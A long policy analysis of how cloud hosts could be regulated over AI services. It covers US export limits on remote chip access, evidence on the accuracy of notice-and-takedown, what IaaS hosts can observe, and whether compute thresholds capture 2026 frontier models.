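To find a chip's TPP, multiply the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Many AI chips perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so they get the same score either way. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP for each chip

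12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 newer chips, scores about 2.9 million. Four of these racks stay just under the limit and a fifth goes over it.

| Equipment | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, enough for Marlpit | 127,000 | 1% |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 2.9 million | 24% |
| 760 H100s | 12 million | 100% |
| Five GB200 NVL72 racks | 14.4 million | 120% |
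| 20,000 H100s | 316 million | 26 times |

The limit is low compared with the needs of a leading AI developer. Suppose a company used 760 H100s for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order would have required a report. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their maximum speed:

760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

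10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 330 million seconds, or about ten and a half years

Using 8-bit numbers might halve that. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which developers must notify the European Commission, would take a little over a year.

A company with 760 H100s could still adapt an existing model or run one for many users, and the government wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. A low limit also makes it harder to divide a large job among several hosts. To finish the 10²⁶ run in a year without any host exceeding the limit, the developer would need about 11 separate data centres. It would also have to make them all work on one model, which is technically difficult and might turn them into linked data centres. But a limit this low also covers ordinary business, such as a Chinese bank that runs a large customer-service chatbot.

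TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim proposed counting total operations. A host can apply a limit on speed when it signs the contract, without tracking months of usage. But a customer that keeps 700 H100s busy for 12 years never reaches the limit, even though it performs more than 10²⁶ operations, while one that rents 800 for a month might. The limit may also apply to several customers' combined computing power. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to access by "companies" in the listed countries, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would probably put a data centre over it.

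### How this "knowledge" differs from knowledge in safe-harbour law

"Knowledge" means much the same in the export regulations as in the 2024 draft cloud rule. A company has knowledge if it is aware that something is highly probable, now or in the future, and it cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts.

Under safe-harbour law, a host's liability depends instead on what it knew about a particular item already on its machines, such as the photographer's portrait. The host can keep its protection by removing the item.

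Under section 744.24, the seller must consider who will use the chips after they arrive. If Nvidia's sales staff read that a Malaysian data centre has signed a huge contract with a Chinese laboratory, Nvidia may know enough to need a licence before any chips are installed. Because the shipment itself is the violation, Nvidia cannot fix the mistake later, as a web host can by removing a picture. Serious violations of export law can bring large fines and, if wilful, prison.

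Export law and copyright law also treat ignorance differently. American courts count deliberate blindness as knowledge in copyright cases too, but a web host that never inspects its customers' files is usually safe. Under export rules, a data centre that never asks who owns its largest customer is in a much weaker position, because the government expects it to ask.

However, the host has an easier question to answer, because it can check a company's headquarters and parent against contracts and public registers without reading the customer's data or deciding whether a picture is lawful. This works well for a subsidiary that uses its parent's name, but less well for a shell company whose owners have tried to hide.

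### A test of who the customer is

Section 744.24 would not help the classmate. Marlpit's eight H100s amount to about 1% of the limit, so its host would not need a licence even if Marlpit moved its headquarters to Shenzhen. If an American company ran a huge undressing service on 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, it would be far above the limit, but the rule would not cover it because the company is American. The rule would cover a Chinese hospital group that used 1,000 H100s to read heart scans. The test does not consider the harm that an AI service does to its users or to other people.

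The rule makes one exception based on what the chips are used for. No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not consider them the same threat to national security. A host that rents raw machines to a Chinese retailer may have to rely on the retailer to say how it uses them. The retailer could later use the same chips to train a chatbot, and the host would then need a licence.

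It is also unclear how far the rule extends beyond IaaS. A customer that rents 1,000 chips clearly has access to computing power. A Chinese company that uses a managed model service only sends requests and receives answers, while the host runs the chips and the model. One could call that indirect access, but it would be hard to say how many chips the company was using, because the host constantly changes how it divides them among all its customers.

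Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it appears to leave out data centres in the United States. If the developer in Shenzhen rents 2,000 H100s in Virginia, nobody has exported the chips. The host in Virginia therefore does not need the permission that the Malaysian host needs because of where its customer is headquartered. Other export controls may still apply, for instance if the host knows that the work is for a foreign weapons programme. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, because its definition does not depend on where the chips are.

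### The government's reasons and the industry's objections

The government's main argument for the rule is consistency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. The dangers listed in the rule include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. If these dangers justify refusing to ship 2,000 H100s to Shenzhen, they also justify a close look at a contract that lets a customer there use the same number remotely. How much the loss of rented chips slows Chinese laboratories is a separate question.

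Companies can still comment on the rule, so the most detailed objections so far come from lawyers who advise them. Morrison Foerster says industry should challenge, in particular, the threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres. Its sharpest criticism is that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies were already using remotely.

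The hosts have the stronger argument. The Bureau had twice advised that supplying cloud computing was outside its rules, and hosts were entitled to believe it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Calling the practice a loophole tends to support the hosts, because it implies that the earlier rules allowed it.

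Another objection is the cost of compliance. Before the government published the rule, Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, reported that limits on remote use could mean more compliance work for cloud providers in Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, likewise expects much closer scrutiny of sales to data centres run by third parties. The burden is uneven because a Singapore-owned host has to wait for a licence before it can receive new chips, whoever its customers are, while an American-owned competitor in Singapore can avoid that wait if its supplier files the reports. The government can reply that American companies are easier to supervise, but the Singapore-owned host may reasonably suspect that the rule also protects its competitor's business.

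Chip makers also worry about sales. SIA (2025), their American trade association, opened its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule by linking the country's lead in semiconductors to its national security and economic strength. If that lead depends on selling chips around the world, a rule that sends foreign data centres to other suppliers could weaken the lead it is meant to protect. The risk depends on whether those suppliers can offer enough good chips. It is greater for running models than for training the largest ones, because a host can run many models on less advanced hardware.

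Companies with questions about the wording also face an unusual difficulty, because the Bureau's staff must interpret a rule that, according to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written itself. Existing hosts need the staff to decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system before their 90 days run out.

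## How accurate notice and takedown has been

Under the export rule, a data centre can look up where its customer is headquartered, but a host that receives a complaint under AB 621 has to decide whether a stranger is right about one of its customers. Web hosts and search engines have handled similar complaints for more than 25 years, mostly about copyright. Researchers have read real complaints, sent false ones as a test, and recreated the decision in a laboratory. They found many doubtful complaints and many companies that acted on them anyway. They have paid much less attention to hosts that ignore valid complaints.

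### Reviews of real complaints

In 2006, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter reviewed 876 copyright notices from a public archive then called Chilling Effects. Nearly 10% did not meet the statute's requirements. Another 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim itself, for example because the copying might be fair use, which American law permits for purposes such as criticism and teaching. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 55% of the notices involved disputes between competitors.

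Senders had mostly written those notices by hand, but ten years later software was sending them by the million. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) used the same archive, now called Lumen, which had received 108 million removal requests between May and October 2013. They drew a random sample of 1,826 and had law students compare the work named in each request with the material at the link. They separately sampled 1,732 requests to Google's image search, because individuals and small businesses send most of those.

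The reviewers called 28.4% of the requests in the main sample questionable, and 70.2% of those in the image sample. One woman in Sweden had sent more than half of the image requests, and without hers the image figure was 36.8%.

| Problem | Main sample | Image search, without the woman in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the problems below, or a rarer one | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Does not properly identify the work or the material, or breaks another formal rule | 15.4% | 2.9% |
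| May be fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Concerns something other than copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Names one work but targets a different one | 4.2% | Not given |
| Sender may not own the copyright | Not given | 6.1% |

A "questionable" request is one that a careful person would want to check again, though it may turn out to be valid. For example, a request that links to a page of search results is defective because the recipient cannot tell which result it concerns, but some of those results may well be pirated. The clearest errors are the 4.2% of requests that targeted a different work. In one, a notice about the singer Usher led to a film called *The House of Usher*. If the unquestioned requests were all sound, between 4% and 28% of requests were wrong. The share could be higher, because when the reviewers could not examine the material, they counted the request as valid unless they found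 another problem. This happened in 26% of cases, usually because the material had disappeared.

Some of the errors did no harm. For example, one enforcement company sent more than 57,000 requests about four file-sharing sites that had closed the year before, and removing links to a closed site doesn't suppress anyone's speech.

Google complied with 97.5% of requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. If that rate applied to the main sample, Google would have granted about 26 of the 28 questionable requests in every 100, even if every request it refused was questionable. The 97.5% figure needs some caution, because Google later told the US Copyright Office that many requests concerned pages that had never been in its search index. Techdirt's *Google Report* quotes an example from January 2017, when Google "honored" more than 16 million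 requests from a single sender.

Google was more selective with images, removing 58.8% of the links. Only 29.8% of those requests were free of doubt, so at least 29 of every 100 requests must have been questionable ones that Google granted. It also turned down many, which suggests that a large company can screen complaints when it receives thousands rather than millions.

The woman in Sweden used the copyright form to complain about posts she considered defamatory or threatening, and in a few cases about professional portraits of herself. Her requests were probably all invalid as copyright notices, but some may have described a real injury. Some of the "error" in these studies comes from people with a genuine grievance who used the only form they could find, and a law written for their grievance would reduce that error.

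### What critics said about the samples

The main objection is that 99.8% of the requests in the archive went to Google's web search. IPWatchdog (2016) argued that the results therefore describe one product of one company and cannot support reform of the whole system. Urban and colleagues themselves warn against extending their figures to all notices. The objection is especially important for cloud hosts because a search engine has no contract with the site whose link it removes, and the site stays online.

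Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright* adds that Google helped pay for the research, and that the reviewers put clerical errors in the same category as abuse. It also disputes their treatment of remixes and cover versions as possible fair use, since a cover normally requires a licence. These criticisms of the 28.4% figure are reasonable, but they apply less to the 4.2%, because confusing a singer with a film is neither a clerical error nor a subtle legal question. Removing every possible fair use case would still leave at least 21% of requests in doubt.

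The reviewers read 1,826 of the 108 million requests. A random sample of that size estimates a percentage to within about 2.3 points, however large the archive is, so the same critic's objection that they read too few is weak. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), a peer-reviewed version, reports 31% for web search and 70% for images, so the result changed little in review.

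Other samples show that the error rate depends heavily on who is complaining. The Stanford list includes a study by Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren of requests to remove 9,890 Israeli web pages from Google's results. Two-thirds of the requests had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from one abusive sender. Of the real copyright requests, at least 88% targeted clear infringements and 5% targeted likely lawful uses. A Brennan Center review of 320 copyright and trademark complaints found that 47% made weak claims or targeted speech with a strong defence.

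The 2016 report's best evidence on hosts, as opposed to search engines, comes from confidential surveys and interviews with 29 online companies. Most said they removed material when in doubt, and four removed everything that anyone complained about. One company with its own review board described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Yet some small hosts have published rejection rates above 50%, and most of the companies still had a person read each notice. The interviews included only six senders of notices, all large copyright owners or their representatives, and none of the people whose material had been removed.

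### False complaints sent as a test

Researchers can test notice and takedown by posting lawful material and then complaining about it, because they know the complaint is wrong. *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace* (Ahlert, Marsden and Yung, 2004) describes a 2003 test that used a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which has long been out of copyright. The researchers posted the chapter on one British and one American host, then complained on behalf of a nonexistent "John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation". According to Ahlert (2004), in *How Liberty was lost on the internet*, the British host removed the chapter almost immediately, while the American host replied with detailed questions.

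The test does not show whether the formal statements that American law requires of a complainant prevent mistaken removals. The researchers stopped before submitting a signed form because they did not want to lie under oath, so nobody knows what the American host would have done with one. It had given no sign of having looked at the page. The test also involved only two companies, and only one of them removed the page. A later review of the evidence by Erickson and Kretschmer describes removal "in nearly all cases", which overstates that result.

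The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom repeated the experiment with ten companies. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes how the group posted an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli, with a line at the bottom stating that it was in the public domain. The group then complained from a free Hotmail address, posing as a lawyer for an invented society. Seven of the ten companies took the text down, one of them in only three hours. Another sent the supposed lawyer its customer's home address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked for them.

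Asking complainants to identify themselves and supply proof gave little protection. Three companies did this with a questionnaire, but two of them accepted a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, and told the customer to remove the page within 48 hours. Only the third, XS4ALL, showed any sign of having read the text. Its lawyer wrote back to explain when the author had died.

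The Dutch test was designed so that the customers never answered the companies' messages. A real customer might have pointed to the line about the public domain, so 70% probably overstates how often such a complaint would succeed against an attentive customer.

In India, Rishabh Dara sent various companies a series of complaints that became less and less reasonable. According to the Stanford list, the companies removed considerably more than they should have, including material he had not complained about. A cloud host could similarly take down services that nobody had complained about, since one machine may run several.

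All three tests are at least 15 years old, and most large companies have since hired specialists. The tests show that a false complaint can work, but not how often people send one.

### Over-removal in a laboratory

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, used a game to look for the cause of over-removal. They paired 148 students, one playing a host and the other a customer. The host had to decide, under time pressure, whether a maze had a solution. A maze with a solution stood for unlawful material, which the host should remove, and a maze without one stood for lawful material. The payoffs imitated a host's legal position, in which wrongly keeping material is riskier than wrongly removing it. A customer could pay to object, but the objection had only a 25% chance of taking effect.

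Hosts got 28% of their decisions wrong in the first half of the session and 42% wrong later. Of the later mistakes, 72% were removals of lawful material. Hosts became less accurate with practice because they learned that removing material was safer.

In a second version, a customer could appeal to an independent body, and the host had to cover the cost if the customer won. Customers objected to 44% of removals instead of 12%, and the share of cases that ended correctly rose from 58% to 75%. The hosts' first decisions did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Most of the gain came from the independent body overruling the hosts, and that body was a computer program that always ruled correctly. A real panel would make mistakes, so 75% is close to a best case.

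The game also had no player in the classmate's position. With the independent body in place, the share of first decisions that wrongly left unlawful material up rose from 12% to 18%, an increase just short of statistical significance. Customers had no reason to appeal against a decision in their favour, so most of the 25% of cases that still ended wrongly were probably of this kind. A fair appeal system would have to be open to both sides. The Digital Services Act lets both complainants and customers take a dispute with an online platform to a certified independent body, although the body's decision does not bind the platform.

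### Why so few people object

American copyright law relies on the counter-notice to correct mistaken removals, but hardly anyone sends one. Only one of the companies and copyright owners that Urban and colleagues consulted received more than a handful a year, and many received none. Fiala and Husovec cite counter-notice rates below 1% of removals. If even 4% of complaints are wrong, most people whose material is wrongly removed don't contest it.

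Customers have good reasons not to contest a removal, since they have to reveal who they are and risk a lawsuit against a company with far better lawyers. In Jon Penney's survey of 1,296 people, also on the Stanford list, only 34% said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong, and women were less willing than men.

Copyright owners say counter-notices are rare because most removals are correct. Nova Southeastern University adds that reposting the material is easier for a user than filling in the counter-notice form. IPWatchdog points out that Google's search service, the source of nearly all the data, has no customers to notify, so the lack of counter-notices there proves nothing. Some counter-notices are also false. One sender of nearly 9,000 notices to Google had received seven counter-notices. Two concerned the sender's own errors, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian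 piracy sites that did not expect a lawsuit.

A French government survey suggests that people object when they think it is worth the trouble. Among internet users who had an upload blocked, 58% challenged the most recent block and 56% of those challenges succeeded, so about a third of these users got their material back. The survey relied on people's own accounts and included blocks by automatic filters as well as removals after complaints. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that users who don't challenge a block agree with it.

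AB 621 has no counter-notice procedure, so it will not produce even this imperfect signal. A business that loses its host after a false complaint may not appear in any record.

### Complaints that hosts ignored

There is less evidence on under-removal, partly because of who collects it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that many of the studies come from researchers with a particular interest in free expression, and hopes to see data from copyright owners, defamation victims and others harmed by online material. The test complaints described above were all false, so those experiments did not measure how quickly hosts respond to true ones.

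The Dutch test also suggests that carelessness can lead hosts to leave unlawful text online as well as to remove lawful text. If the text had been unlawful, half of the ten companies would have failed a genuine victim on the first attempt, even though 70% eventually complied with the fraudulent complaint. One company never dealt with the complaint, a second lost it, a third warned its customer but forgot to remove the page, and XS4ALL did not answer the first two messages. A fifth, UPC, refused to act because the complainant used a free email address, which was sensible in the circumstances but would also have turned away a real teenager with a Hotmail account.

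Court records show that Cox and Akanoc also kept serving customers despite repeated complaints. These cases reached court because the companies' conduct was unusually bad, so they show that under-removal happens but not how common it is. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 362 posts after 1,704 requests under Germany's hate speech law. The low rate might mean that Facebook was lax or that most of the requests were wrong.

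Removed material can also be reposted, a problem copyright owners call "whack-a-mole" because each new copy needs a new notice. Nova Southeastern University complains that the 2016 report gives the subject less than a page, and cites the composer Maria Schneider, who told Congress that she spends countless hours trying to get her music taken down, mostly without success. The grievance is credible, and reposting makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. If pirates repost a song a hundred times, its owner sends a hundred correct notices and the error rate falls, while the song remains available throughout. The main studies do not provide good data on how often removed material returns.

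Over-removal can be persistent. Erickson and Kretschmer tracked 1,839 music video parodies posted in 2012, many of which the law should have protected. Within four years, 40.8% were gone, though copyright notices accounted for only part of the loss.

### The newest records

The European Union's transparency database is a much larger source of data. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms send the European Commission their reasons for each removal or restriction, and the Commission publishes them in the database. The entries show what kind of rule the platform applied, whether software made the decision and how long the material had been up. That time varies widely, and some illegal material stayed online for weeks or months.

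The database cannot show whether the decisions were right, because the entries do not include the removed material. It also leaves out complaints that platforms rejected, so it does not directly measure under-removal. Most entries cite a platform's own rules rather than a law. The database is also of little use for assessing cloud hosts, because a company that only rents out machines does not have to contribute. Readers can easily mistake a large number of removals for success. Balkinization's *why there is no due process online* (2019) made this criticism of the European Commission, whose officials were presenting rising removal rates as a sign of progress.

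There is even less evidence about the accuracy of removals under the Take It Down Act. Its removal process has applied only since May 2026, and the Act does not require platforms to publish the requests they receive. There does not yet appear to be a public sample for estimating how many requests are false or how many valid ones platforms miss. Such a sample will also be harder to assemble than a copyright archive, because researchers cannot publish the intimate pictures for outsiders to check.

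### What carries over to AI services

Suppose cloud hosts receive 1,000 complaints under a law like AB 621, each about a different AI service, and 300 of them are wrong. If the hosts act on 97% of complaints, whether right or wrong, they close 291 lawful services and 679 unlawful ones. The first row of the table shows this case, with figures taken roughly from Google's web search. The second row assumes that only 4.2% of complaints are wrong, the same share as the clear mismatches. In the third, hosts investigate and reject half of the wrong complaints, but also a fifth of the right ones.

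| Assumption | Lawful services closed | Unlawful services closed | Unlawful services left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 wrong, hosts act on 97% | 291 | 679 | 21 |
| 42 wrong, hosts act on 97% | 41 | 929 | 29 |
| 300 wrong, hosts investigate | 150 | 560 | 140 |

Hosts that investigate keep 141 more lawful services running than those in the first row, but also 119 more unlawful ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A legislator who thinks an undressing site does ten times as much harm as the loss of a lawful business would prefer the careless hosts.

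Assuming that every complaint concerns a different service makes careless hosts look better than they are, because a popular undressing site has many victims who may complain. Suppose the 700 correct complaints concern only 50 sites, while the 300 wrong ones concern 300 separate businesses. Hosts that act on 97% of complaints will close all 50 sites, since each attracts about 14 complaints, and they will also close 291 honest businesses. More than 85% of the closures will then be mistaken, although only 30% of the complaints were. The error rate could instead be lower per closure than per complaint if a few malicious people sent most of the false complaints about a few targets, as the woman in Sweden did.

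Neither 30% nor 97% seems likely to apply to cloud hosts. Software sent nearly all of the web search requests, whereas AB 621 limits who can complain and requires evidence, which should exclude automated complaints and those from competitors. But individuals made more mistakes than the software did. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016) treats the image requests as a crude guide to what small hosts receive, which makes 36.8% the more worrying comparison. Many of the defects in that sample, such as fair use and doubtful ownership, would not matter in a complaint about a fake nude.

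Other errors would take their place. A reviewer can compare a song with a film in a minute, but can't tell from a picture whether the woman in it signed a consent form, or whether making such pictures is the main purpose of the business. Official complaints are not always reliable either. FlokiNET, a hosting company, says Germany's federal police sent it a false notice, did not answer its request for clarification, and withdrew the notice only after a journalist contacted them. The company was a party to the dispute, but its account suggests that a host should check even a prosecutor's letter.

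The 97% rate may be too high for some customers and too low for others. Google loses almost nothing when it drops a link. A cloud host loses rent when it drops a customer, so it has a reason to investigate a complaint about a large developer but very little reason to investigate one about Marlpit. Over-removal would therefore fall mainly on small businesses, and under-removal would favour large ones.

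The greatest difference is how much a mistake can take down. Most of the copyright studies count links, files or pages, but a mistake by a cloud host can take a whole server offline. According to EFF's *Independent Media Center*, a server that Rackspace hosted for the Independent Media Center, a network of news sites, went offline in October 2004, on the day the FBI says it faxed Rackspace a subpoena. A subpoena ordinarily demands evidence, not the shutdown of a publication. A low error rate per complaint would do little to help Marlpit's five employees if one false complaint shut down the company's machines in the same way.

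## What a cloud host can see and control

A company that rents out servers may be able to act only on a whole machine, as the Independent Media Center discovered, while Google can remove one link and leave the rest of a site alone. Companies differ just as much in what they can observe. Shared liability relies on a host to spot dangerous customers, notice-based liability relies on it to check complaints, and a reporting rule relies on it to recognise large training runs. Each of these is reasonable to expect from only some intermediaries.

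| | Access provider | Web host | IaaS host | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | The subscriber's | The customer's | The customer's, or only a reseller's | The customer's, seldom the end user's |
| Traffic | Which servers a subscriber contacts, when and how much | Visits to the site | Volume, timing and destinations | Every request the customer sends |
| Chip-hours | None | General processor use | Every chip, by the hour | Every chip, and how much each customer uses the model |
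| Stored files | None | Yes, unless the customer encrypted them | On its disks, but normally closed to its staff | Whatever customers upload |
| Prompts and outputs | No, if encrypted | Only if the site stores them or passes them through | Not normally | Yes, while the model processes them |
| Narrowest action | Block a site or disconnect a subscriber | Delete one item | Stop one machine | Refuse one request |

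When an end user sends Marlpit the classmate's photograph, his access provider can tell that he contacted Marlpit's site at nine in the evening and exchanged a few megabytes. The web host that serves Marlpit's pages can open a saved picture if a complaint gives its address. The photograph also passes through the memory of the IaaS host's GPU, but the host's ordinary tools don't display it. A managed model service would usually need the photograph and the instruction in readable form.

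A host's options for intervening follow the same pattern. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for an IaaS host to cut off an account, but they found no way to block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A managed service can refuse the instruction to undress the classmate and still accept the next request, for a tidier headshot. It can't tell whether the person pictured consented, so it would probably have to refuse all requests for nude images of real people, including those from adults who want pictures of themselves.

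The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that AI companies prepare verified ways to shut down their own models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. The developer should have that duty because it can withdraw one model from every cloud it uses. An IaaS host could only switch off the developer's machines in its own data centres, along with everything else running on them.

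### What bills and hardware data show

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. They sort the information into layers. The top layer contains names, payment cards and internet addresses, which a customer can falsify. Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long, and the customer can do little or nothing to alter them. Measurements of the cluster show its power use and the traffic between machines. Some hosts also measure how busy each chip is and how fast data moves in and out of its memory. The bottom layer contains the customer's code and data, which hosts typically cannot inspect.

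A host can use its bills to calculate the most computing a customer could have done, as Egan and Heim's scheme requires. A developer that rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days could perform about 10²⁶ operations, but only about 4 × 10²⁵ if the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed. Both figures double if the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which the bill doesn't show. Counters on the chips can narrow the range, but even an exact count may combine several projects. The calculated maximum is therefore better for ruling customers out than for proving that a customer exceeded a threshold. For example, it rules out Marlpit, which has eight chips, as a secret developer of the largest models.

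Hardware data doesn't show whether Marlpit's pictures are abusive. An image model performs roughly the same calculations to make a nude as to make a headshot, so the two look much the same in the data, even if the host measures every chip perfectly.

### How far a host can tell training from running a model

A large training run is recognisable. Thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular patterns, while little traffic leaves the data centre. A service that runs a finished model constantly exchanges data with the outside world, and its load usually rises and falls with its users' daily activity.

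Software can learn such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that told ten designs of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at MIT. The test did not measure whether it could tell training from use. Researchers in this field have also mostly generated their own examples on a few kinds of hardware, and a commercial data centre is much more varied.

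Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a host checks 1,000 customers, 20 of whom are training a very large model, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would find 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged customers would not be training such a model. The host could ask all 68 what they were doing, which would be a manageable nuisance, but it should not report them all to the government or cut them off.

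The boundary between training a model and serving users has also become harder to draw since 2024, because developers now do much of their training through reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model produces many answers, and a program scores them and adjusts the model. Producing the answers is the same kind of work as serving users, so part of a training run can resemble ordinary use.

The developer, unlike the host, knows why it started each job. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job with its chip-hours and purpose, and publish how they divide their computing between research and serving customers. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside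 frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. A host could help such a system in a modest way by providing its invoices, which show how many chip-hours the developer bought. An auditor could then check whether the log accounts for all of them.

### What encryption and contracts keep from the host

Encryption protects a customer's data when it is stored on a disk or crossing a network. But a machine ordinarily has to decrypt data to compute with it, and the host owns the machine. An IaaS host could therefore read much of the data it is said to be unable to see, but has promised not to. According to Heim and colleagues, hosts open customers' data without permission only to keep the system working or to comply with the law, and they typically audit employees' access.

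A legislature could override a promise of that kind, but it would have more difficulty with confidential computing, in which the chip protects code and data while it works on them, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, and hosts increasingly offer it. A hospital could use it to analyse patients' scans on rented GPUs without trusting the host's staff. Marlpit could use it too, and its host would then be even less able to confirm a complaint by inspecting the machine.

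The same technology could let a customer prove one fact and keep the rest secret. A developer might show a regulator that it ran a required safety test without handing over the model. In principle, Marlpit could prove that it applied an approved filter to every picture. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. A customer that benefits from secrecy would also have little reason to volunteer such proof.

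Contracts matter most for a managed model service, which handles prompts in readable form. The service can process a prompt without keeping it, and some AI companies offer business customers terms under which the company retains nothing. Under those terms the service can still refuse a request as it arrives, but it may have no record to check when the classmate complains a month later. If it keeps everything, it can check her complaint, but it also holds a large archive of other people's medical questions, legal drafts and photographs.

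### Testing the 10²⁶ threshold on the models of 2026

A host can count operations without reading anything confidential, which is one reason proposed reporting rules use operation counts. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) supported the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's executive order. They called it imperfect but expected it to exclude the models of the time and capture the next generation of large ones.

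That forecast has held up poorly, at least for one leading developer. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a paper by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026) with data on the company's training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, many of the models used "considerably less", and the figure includes the training that follows the first run.

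If hosts had been required to report each model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, their reports would have left out most of the year's Claude releases, though they might have included the largest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded that threshold, but this is a guess. He previously estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for one of the company's smaller model families, but now considers that too high. His correction supports keeping records, because outsiders who estimate training compute from prices and chip counts can be wrong by a wide margin.

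A report based on the customer's total use would have given a different result. Anthropic trains several models a year, runs experiments and serves many users, so its total almost certainly passed 10²⁶ even though most of its individual models did not. Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme measures customers' use in roughly this way and would still cover a company of that size. But the government already knows about Anthropic, and a report is more useful when it identifies an unfamiliar developer. Such a developer is increasingly likely to stay under the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

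backslashN regards Anthropic's figures as very bad news for international agreements that rely on measuring computing. Nesov answers that how bad they are depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. A developer could then match it with 10²⁶, right at the threshold, and any further gain in efficiency would put the same abilities below it. A fixed threshold is therefore hard to defend, even if it was set correctly at the start.

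California's SB 53 partly avoids the problem by regulating the developer. Training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations makes a company a "frontier developer", so the law can cover the company even if some of its models are missed. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An IaaS host would struggle to apply that test because, although it can add up a customer's chip-hours, it can't see whether a job in June modified January's model or started a new one, and the developer may have done part of the work in another company's data centre. A company also qualifies if it has started training and "intends to use" enough computing, in the words of the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and a host can't determine that intention from usage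 records.

The department has to review these definitions every year. One of its aims, under Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, is a definition "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The number of computing operations meets that aim better than most alternatives. Kaplan discusses limits that OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed in November, based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Loss may follow ability more closely than the amount of computing does, but measuring it requires access to the model, so an IaaS host could not check it.

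### What a lower threshold would cost

The obvious response is to lower the threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days if the chips run at 34% of their maximum speed. Calculated from the H100's maximum 16-bit speed, with the same 34%, about 38,000 would be enough. The table uses the smaller number and assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

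| Threshold | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 38,000 | $165 million |
| 10²⁵ | 3,800 | $17 million |
| 10²⁴ | 380 | $1.7 million |
| 10²³ | 38 | $170,000 |

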